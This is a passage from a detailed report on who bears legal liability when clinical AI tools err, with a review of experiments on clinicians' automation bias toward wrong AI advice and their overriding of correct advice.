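California generally forbids hospitals to employ doctors, with exceptions that include some teaching hospitals, so a hospital sued over its choice of software might argue that an independent doctor should have caught the error. Section 1714.48 would have stopped the hospital from using that argument to escape liability entirely. Even without the section, the hospital may be liable for the doctor's negligence if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked there.

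### A federal bill that would protect developers

The federal RISE Act (S. 2081), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, takes the opposite approach. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how it trained, tested and designed the model, tell professionals about the model's known failures and suitable uses, and keep those documents up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill has not become law and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

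The RISE Act would extend the reasoning of the learned-intermediary rule well beyond warnings. Under the existing rule, a developer that warned doctors adequately could still be sued for building the model carelessly. The bill would block that claim too if the developer met its conditions. Clinicians would learn more about the software, as they would have under early versions of AB 2575, but they would also lose a co-defendant.

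In the $1.4 million case, a protected developer would owe nothing, and the clinician would owe the full $1 million in economic damages but perhaps not all of the non-economic damages. The Supreme Court of California held in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992) that when a jury divides non-economic damages, it must count the fault of an employer who is immune from suit. If courts treated a protected developer the same way, the clinician would still owe only $160,000 of those damages, and the patient could not recover the developer's $240,000 share.

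The best argument for the bill is that developers who fear lawsuits may hide their models' weaknesses or avoid medicine. Publishing a known failure could prevent more harm than a lawsuit years later. But the developer would keep its protection even if it could have fixed the failure cheaply. It would only have to describe the problem, and every clinician who used the software would then have to guard against it.

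### The EU's rule on other people's mistakes

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, expressly including software. Article 13 does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defective sepsis model and a careless nurse together injure a patient, the developer owes the patient full compensation, but can then try to recover part of it from the hospital or nurse under national law.

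In the example, the developer would owe the whole $1.4 million if national law allowed the same damages for pain and suffering. That is $160,000 more than in California with the defence barred. More importantly, the share a jury assigned to the clinician would not affect what the patient could collect from the developer.

The patient must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts may presume either in some circumstances, such as when the developer withholds relevant evidence. A developer could argue that occasional false alarms do not make an advisory tool defective, and if it wins, the court does not need to consider Article 13.

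Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after that date, so the older rules will still govern many tools already in use. The 1985 directive had a similar rule about third parties, but it was uncertain whether that directive covered software.

### Are clinicians "liability sinks"?

Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hospitals may reduce clinicians to a quick check on the AI while the law holds the clinicians responsible for the result. A clinician in this position is a "liability sink" who absorbs the legal consequences of the AI's errors. Lawton and colleagues think this is unfair because the clinician may not understand how the AI reached its recommendation or have much practical control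 over it.

The idea resembles the "moral crumple zone" that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where investigators first emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the control panel had misled the operators about whether a valve was closed.

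Hospitals' own arguments give this theory some support. The coalition against AB 2575 told senators in August that clinicians "retain full oversight and responsibility", according to the California Hospital Association's letter. If so, it is hard to see why they should need permission to override an alert. Melissa Beebe believed she needed a physician's approval to ignore one, so she would have been largely responsible for a decision she had little control over.

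On the other hand, the person who sees the patient is often best placed to prevent the harm. Adam Hart noticed a dialysis catheter that made the recommended fluids dangerous. The software's developer could not have noticed it without being in the room. If clinicians faced no consequences for missing such dangers, some might check less carefully, and patients would lose a protection that testing cannot replace.

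That is a good reason to hold a clinician partly responsible when she had the information, time and authority to catch the error, but it does not justify releasing the developer from liability. A nurse who notices that a score makes no sense can prevent one injury, but only the developer can correct the model for every hospital that uses it. The developer has less reason to make that correction if it escapes liability whenever a nurse also made a mistake.

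Comparative fault can give both of them a reason to take care if juries divide the blame sensibly. Juries may not do so, given that participants in the experiment on dividing fault often shifted the AI's share to its user and the victim. AB 2575 would not have stopped a jury from assigning 90 percent of the fault to a nurse.

The hospital or its insurer usually pays malpractice claims against employed clinicians. But unlike the developer, the clinician has the payment recorded in a federal database that hospitals check before they grant privileges, and may face a licensing board investigation.

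### Contracts that move the cost

A contract between a developer and a hospital can change who finally pays, whatever the jury decides. It may cap the developer's liability to the hospital, perhaps at a year's fees. It may also contain an indemnity, a promise by the hospital to reimburse the developer for any damages the developer has to pay. In the $1.4 million case, a full indemnity would make the hospital cover the developer's $840,000. If the hospital also employed the clinician, it would pay everything.

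Contract terms that shift liability from software sellers to hospitals and clinicians are older than modern AI. Koppel and Kreda (2009), in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause*, found that sellers of health records software used such terms even for harm caused by faults in the software. The sellers justified this with the idea behind the learned-intermediary rule, that clinicians should recognise and correct the software's errors.

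A patient who did not sign the contract can still sue the developer. Section 1714.48 did not mention indemnities, so a developer that lost in court could have used one to recover the money from the hospital. The EU directive similarly bars a manufacturer from limiting its liability to the injured person by contract, but largely leaves companies free to divide the cost between themselves.

In California, courts enforce a promise to pay for another company's own negligence only if the wording is clear, and a company cannot use a contract to excuse its own fraud or deliberate harm. The state's Supreme Court decided in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) that a hospital cannot make patients sign away their right to sue for negligence. A private employer generally has to cover the losses its staff incur in doing their jobs, so a hospital could not normally make an employed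 nurse cover the cost. An independent doctor does not have this protection, and by clicking to accept a developer's terms, she may promise to check every output and to reimburse the developer if a patient sues.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate these terms before they buy. A large hospital group could insist that the developer pay for faults in its model while the hospital pays for mistakes in how staff use it. A small clinic may have to accept whatever the developer offers. Clinicians seldom take part in these negotiations, although a union with a say in choosing AI tools could ask to see the contract.

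Some developers accept more of the risk. Digital Diagnostics, whose software detects diabetic eye disease from images, has said it takes responsibility for the accuracy of the diagnosis. It had little choice, because the software's main selling point is that no specialist has to check the result.

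## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Clinicians often can't tell when the AI is wrong, though the protections described so far assume they can. In one recent experiment, doctors let dangerous AI advice through about one time in six. In another, nurses and doctors accepted wrong advice half the time, and in a third experiment, pathologists agreed with it more than three times in four. The figures vary partly because some errors are much easier to spot than others. They also depend on what researchers count, since most of the pathologists' wrong answers were no worse than their answers without the AI.

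### How researchers measure automation bias

The fairest measure of automation bias compares decisions made with wrong advice to decisions made on the same cases with no advice. Suppose 100 nurses assess a patient whose sepsis alert is false, and 50 start treatment. If another 100 nurses assess the same patient without an alert and 38 start treatment, the alert accounts for only about 12 of the 50 decisions to treat.

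Many experiments compare wrong advice with right advice and have no group without advice. This usually produces a bigger gap than comparing wrong advice with no advice, because it combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that clinicians can make when using AI. A clinician makes a commission error by acting on a false recommendation despite evidence against it, and an omission error by failing to act because the AI didn't prompt her. Ms Dee, the nurse in Mello's hypothetical case, may have made an omission error if she watched Mr Park less closely because no alert had appeared.

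Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) come close to the ideal comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states written cases based on real patients who were struggling to breathe. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers analysed the predictions that a filter had marked as potentially harmful, about nine in ten of which were wrong.

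Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time without AI (95 percent confidence interval 47 to 75) and 50 percent of the time when they saw the AI's predictions (36 to 65). The intervals overlap, but in a statistical model that allowed for differences between patients and between clinicians, the drop was very unlikely to be due to chance. With the predictions, clinicians treated a condition the patient didn't have 55 percent of the time, up from 40 percent, and left a real condition untreated 41 percent of the time, up from 31 percent.

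### Acting on a false recommendation

The same problem arises with language models, whose wrong advice can be more persuasive because they can produce fluent arguments for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

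Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

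Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice the average. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have without any. It does show that neither a training course nor the freedom to ignore the AI was enough to protect them. There was also no untrained group, so we don't know how much the course helped.

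The evidence on nurses is weaker. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians. Each read 21 short fictional cases and accepted or rejected an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The AI was wrong in 11 cases, and participants learned after each case whether it had been right. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

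That is a poor result, but it may be weak evidence of what happens on a hospital ward. The participants came from a paid online panel that didn't give the researchers proof of their licences. Most were nurses judging diagnoses, which is usually a doctor's job, and the study again had no group without advice. A more useful finding is that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, even though they had accepted half of the wrong ones. They rated their trust after each decision, so they may have had doubts without acting on them, or the question may have prompted the doubts.

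Doctors did much better in a more realistic setting. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, then saw an AI recommendation and could change the doses. In two of the six cases, the AI recommended a dangerously high or low dose. Doctors said they would stop 83 percent of these unsafe recommendations (75 to 91), or 92 percent including cases where they asked for a senior opinion. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then argued from a script for a different decision, but doctors seldom gave in.

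The errors were easier to catch in this experiment because the unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the doctors chose their own doses before seeing the AI's. The researchers also asked them directly whether they would stop the recommendation, which nobody does on a busy shift. Eye-tracking data from half the doctors showed that they looked more at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but did not go back to the chart or the monitor any more often, so they apparently recognised the strange doses on sight. They might have missed a dose that looked normal but was wrong for the particular patient.

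### Missing what the AI did not flag

An omission error, where the AI fails to flag a problem, is harder to catch because the clinician has no recommendation to question. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The AI missed 14 cancers in the set. The median reader found 71 percent of those cancers without AI and 39 percent with it.

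The readers could see the whole image both times, but eye-tracking showed that they paused on slightly fewer places per second when the AI had missed the cancer (0.44 compared with 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who see this as a sign of reduced search effort. The difference is small compared with the number of cancers missed, so readers may also have noticed some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had marked nothing there.

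False alarms didn't have the same effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' median specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss a false mark. The marks may even have reassured them, because the product scores each one out of 100 and displays scores as low as 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with three AI marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers reported a suspicious area without AI, and two did with it.

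Both results could also have occurred because the readers were more reluctant to call women back in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The study can't rule this out because all the readings without AI came first. It included only six normal mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked, too few to tell whether this happened.

Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had a similar result to the mammography study, though. For a second group of 134 clinicians, the AI withheld the predictions that the filter had marked as harmful and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that the message was not a judgment about the patient. They still left 42 percent of real conditions untreated, compared with 31 percent when no AI was involved, while their rate of unnecessary treatment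 returned to normal. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, or that the diagnoses the AI displayed came to mind more easily.

For a nurse, this may matter more than false alerts do. A sepsis system issues no alerts for most patients most of the time, and each period without one could make her slightly less watchful.

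### Two earlier studies, and what later work changed

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested BI-RADS categories, the standard ratings of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and falsely told them that the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

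These drops overstate the harm, because the study compared wrong suggestions with right ones on different mammograms and did not measure what the radiologists would have decided without AI. Taib and colleagues tested a real product and had each reader assess the same images with and without it. The loss was smaller than most of those in the earlier study, but still large for such experienced readers.

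Some clinicians who follow wrong AI advice might also have followed it if it had come from a colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried.

The second early study, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a bad model. It surveyed clinicians in 13 states, using cases of the same breathing problem as the team's later work. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent without AI. It rose by 4.4 percentage points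 with an ordinary model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model. Explaining the biased model's predictions did not prevent this drop. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

The later experiment used the ordinary errors of a working model and still found a 12-point drop. The objection that no hospital would buy a deliberately biased model therefore does not apply to it.

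Newer work also complicates the finding about explanations. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public on skin conditions. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when the AI was wrong, a fluent explanation from a language model lowered the public's accuracy by about 21 percent, but not the physicians'. Physicians can check the explanation against what they already know, while lay people may treat it as further evidence that the AI is right.

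| Study | Who decided | What the wrong advice was compared with | Correct in the comparison | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2025 | Hospital clinicians | No advice | 62% | 50% |
| Taib and colleagues | Experienced mammogram readers | No advice | 71% of cancers | 39% of cancers |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2023 | Hospital clinicians | No advice | 73% | 11.3 points lower |
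| Qazi and colleagues | Doctors trained in AI | Right advice | 84.9% | 73.3%, with errors in half the cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | Right advice on other images | 82.3% | 45.5% |

### What makes clinicians more likely to follow bad advice

Inexperience is the clearest risk factor for following wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step 77.3 percent of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. When the patient had cancer, their score fell from 92 to 48 percent. The scores of residents in their last two years barely changed,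 from 90.7 to 89.3 percent. Each group had only ten residents, but other studies have found a similar pattern. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an index of how far the AI misled people about ear infections fell steadily from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience.

Length of training may matter too. In Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, although the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain the difference.

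Yet the NHS mammogram readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed cancers they had found before. Experience may protect clinicians better against false recommendations than against an AI's failure to flag a problem, because a false recommendation gives an expert something to disagree with.

Less experienced clinicians often gain the most from good AI advice and are harmed the most by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, an emergency care study, makes the same point about junior doctors who use AI to find collapsed lungs on X-rays, though its evidence of harm comes from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and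 colleagues. PASNAP, the Pennsylvania union, wants to ban new clinicians from using AI, which would prevent some errors but would also take AI away from the clinicians it could help most.

There is otherwise little evidence from emergency departments. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that warnings about trainees trusting language models too readily come from opinion pieces and surveys.

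Clinicians also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This suggests that a nurse who sees only a risk score would be more likely to go along with the AI than a radiologist who can look again at the spot it has marked.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment about whether the figure was above 25 percent. The rate for wrong advice alone must be higher, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. Under time pressure, the 7 percent share stayed the same, but the experts' final estimates were further from the truth. The researchers had too little data for formal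 tests, and a timed experiment is a poor approximation of the pressure on an understaffed night shift.

In the dermatology study, clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own view. Columbia University reports that this effect was particularly strong among physicians when they saw a language model's explanation first. The obvious response is to make clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer. Experiments involving radiologists who read a scan twice suggest that jurors prefer this too.

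But deciding first can make physicians less accurate when the AI is usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after giving their own. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored higher than unaided physicians. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 percent overall, compared with 82 percent for those who saw it second, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16). Deferring to a good adviser improves decisions on average, which is one reason people do it.

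Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether AI advice is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it did not. They tended to be more confident with the AI than without it, but their confidence did not track whether the AI was right. Telling clinicians how reliable the advice is may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with advice that was wrong half the time. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not. Because the doctors saw both cues together, it is unclear which one helped.

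People have good reason to stop checking a system that is usually right. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists used to an accurate AI may not notice when a software update makes it worse. Clinicians also don't reliably learn from an AI's failures. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that wrongly sorted patients into two groups, along with evidence that a treatment worked equally well in both. The physicians continued to trust the AI's groups. In a second experiment, the treatment didn't work for anyone, and the physicians didn't notice that either.

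### Does long use make clinicians worse?

These experiments lasted only hours or weeks. Over years, clinicians who rely on AI might also lose the skill they need to catch its errors. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may turn into cancer. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) describes a study in which experienced doctors who had been using AI became worse at finding these growths without it.

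The study compared results from before and after the AI arrived, so something else may also have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also covered only one visual task. Medical Economics cites colonoscopy as the documented example and describes the loss of other skills, such as diagnosis, as a possibility. A nurse who has learned to recognise sepsis by sight and touch may keep that skill because she still examines patients every day. A nurse who trains on a ward where the AI has always done the first screening is a greater concern, because she may never develop the skill.

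If clinicians' skills do fade, a hospital can't rely on them indefinitely to catch the AI's errors. They may be best at it in the first year, when they still clearly remember working without AI.

### From planted errors to real patients

Researchers include far more AI errors in their experiments than a clinician would meet at work. The AI was wrong in 30 percent of the test cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and in almost half of those in the NHS study. This design is sensible because researchers would need thousands of cases to learn anything at realistic error rates, but it means the raw error rates can't be used to forecast errors in practice.

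*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI assistance. The researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's advice. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses (2.3 percent), and the pathologists agreed with it in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, they had been right on their own but switched to the AI's wrong answer.

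About one in ten AI errors turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, close to the 12 points in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. AI errors were rare, so this affected only 0.2 percent of all diagnoses. In 477 cases, the pathologists were wrong without the AI but right with it. Despite automation bias, patients in the pathology trial would have been much better off with the AI.

For a lawyer asking how well pathologists catch errors they are capable of catching, the results are worse. The pathologists avoided repeating the AI's mistake in only 27 cases. Even if they had been right on their own in all 27, they abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 of 39 cases, so the rate is at least 31 percent. A few of those 12 may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because the pathologists also did worse with the AI in 20 other cases without adopting an AI error.

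Rare errors may also be harder to catch, in which case experiments would overstate how often clinicians notice them. Jeremy Wolfe's research on visual search, discussed in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), shows that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In breast screening, for example, only about 0.4 percent of women have cancer. Something similar could happen with AI errors, since a nurse who has seen two hundred accurate scores has little reason to examine the next one closely.

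However, clinicians at work may follow wrong advice less often than participants in these experiments did, because they usually know far more about their patients than a written case can tell them. Adam Hart could see his patient's dialysis catheter, and Melissa Beebe knew about her patient's leukaemia. Participants in most of the experiments could only reread a page of text. They also had no patient to harm, although some knew they were being tested and may have been more careful than usual as a result.

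Evidence from routine care is scarce and mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is more reassuring. Specialists' notes on patients whom a chatbot had already assessed were statistically indistinguishable from their other notes, so the specialists were probably not copying its conclusions wholesale. But this comparison could easily miss a few cases in which a specialist followed a bad suggestion.

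### A right that depends on noticing

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that automation bias, unlike fatigue, is "invisible from the inside". A study of 185 medical students, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, supports this. The 65 students whose answers improved after they used AI and the 26 whose answers got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement.

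A right to override doesn't help a clinician who doesn't suspect that the AI is wrong. AB 2575 would have protected her if she rejected the AI's advice, but she wouldn't think to reject it. Her hospital can comply fully with AB 1979 even if she accepts a wrong score without questioning it. A Texas nurse has to object before she acts, which she can't do if she hasn't noticed a problem.

The law could help a clinician who doubts the advice but follows it because she fears for her job, as Beebe did. The nurses and doctors in the experiment may also have had doubts, since they accepted half of the wrong recommendations but then rated them lower than the right ones. However, none of them could lose a job in the experiment, so something other than that fear made them comply.

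AB 2575's protection for clinicians who rely on AI, and its limit on blaming them, would have mattered more for errors that nobody notices. But a hospital could still have accused her of failing to exercise independent judgment.

In a malpractice case, both sides could use the research. Suppose a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI also missed. Her lawyer could point out that the median reader in the NHS study found only 39 percent of such cancers with the AI, which suggests that a reasonably careful radiologist might well have missed this one. The patient's lawyer could reply that the same readers found 71 percent without it. The radiologist's argument is strong under the older standard of care, which is based on custom, wherever most radiologists use AI, but it is weaker under the American Law Institute's newer standard.

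Ms Dee's case is even harder because she received no recommendation that she could override. To use AB 2575's rule against the developer, Mr Park's family would first have had to persuade a court that a score nobody saw counted as an "output" she had failed to override.

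## How often do clinicians override AI advice that is right?

In recent experiments, clinicians who saw a correct AI diagnosis still gave a wrong one between 6 and 30 percent of the time. Doctors override ordinary drug warnings far more often, but many of those overrides are justified. Unwarranted overrides matter more as AI improves, because more of its advice is right and clinicians have fewer errors to correct.

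### Why doctors dismiss drug warnings

The best-studied overrides are of warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of drug interaction warnings (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of medication alert and found override rates of 46.2 to 96.2 percent.

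It is much less clear how many of these overrides were mistakes. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts checked doctors' reasons against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy warnings, but the share of appropriate overrides ranged from zero to 95 percent for drug interaction warnings. Some of these judgments may have been generous, because "will monitor" was one of the most common reasons doctors gave and there was no confirmation that they had done so.

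The clearest evidence of harm comes from intensive care. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate. They found 2.74 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides, fewer than a fifth of the total, therefore preceded more than half of the events (about 74 of 129).

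Even so, it is unclear whether the warnings prevent much harm overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction warnings modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 0.56 to 1.34). The interval includes both a useful benefit and a small harm.

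Doctors dismiss so many warnings partly because of alert fatigue, in which frequent alerts wear down clinicians' attention until dismissing them becomes a habit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study used nurses' self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

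Doctors' habit of overriding alerts is understandable. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3 percent) clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure is probably lower than for alerts in general. A doctor who dismissed all of those alerts unread would have been right 93 percent of the time, but would also have missed the few that could have prevented harm, a danger that *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out.

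Override rates also depend on the design of the alert. At one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 percent, and reminders stopped about 1 percent, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. An override rate can therefore reflect the software's settings more than the doctors' judgment.

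These figures transfer only partly to AI. A drug warning usually applies a fixed rule to something the doctor already knows, such as the patient's other prescriptions, and she can dismiss it and carry on with her plan. When she rejects an AI diagnosis, she has to commit to a different one. She may also have asked for the AI's opinion, in which case it doesn't interrupt her. An AI sepsis alert is more like a drug warning, since it appears without being requested and is often false.

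### Right diagnoses that doctors rejected

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 orthopaedic doctors in China written cases of 40 rare diseases. The doctors diagnosed all 40, then saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and diagnosed the cases again on the same day. With its help, mid-career doctors went from 42.2 to 68.8 percent correct and senior doctors from 58.7 to 83.3 percent. Both groups still did worse than the model alone, which was right in 36 cases (90 percent).

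After seeing the model's suggestions, the doctors still got 437 of 1,680 diagnoses wrong. The model was wrong in four cases, which can account for at most 168 of those errors (4 cases × 42 doctors). The doctors were therefore wrong in at least 269 (18 percent) of the other 1,512 diagnoses, where the model had given the right answer. When doctors started with a wrong diagnosis and then saw the right one, they failed to adopt it at least 38 percent of the time. No doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis, even when the model was wrong. These doctors trusted themselves too much, perhaps because the researchers had warned them that the suggestions might be incorrect. Some of the errors may also reflect strict scoring, which counted a diagnosis as wrong if it was too broad.

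*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. The 101 American radiologists in the study received 20 cases with scans, and most of the radiologists also received diagnoses from GPT-4. They rejected 10 to 19 percent of correct diagnoses that came with little or no explanation, 12 to 25 percent when GPT-4 listed five possibilities, and 6 to 9 percent when it explained its reasoning step by step.

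Earlier research, summarised in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations make people follow AI more without helping them tell right advice from wrong. However, radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations accepted more of the right diagnoses than those who saw only an answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones (30 percent, compared with 25 to 31). GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

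The gap was larger in *RareLens* (2026), which tested a language model on the whole course of care for rare diseases. The model alone fully succeeded in 21.3 percent of cases, compared with 10.0 percent for physicians using it and 0.8 percent for unaided physicians. If the cases were comparable, physicians using the model fell short in at least half of the cases where it would have fully succeeded alone. A physician who adopted most of a good plan but changed one part might have been counted as a failure.

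| Study | AI tested | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, mid-career doctors | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% |
| Li and colleagues, senior doctors | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |
| *RareLens* | RareLens | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Everett and colleagues | Custom GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

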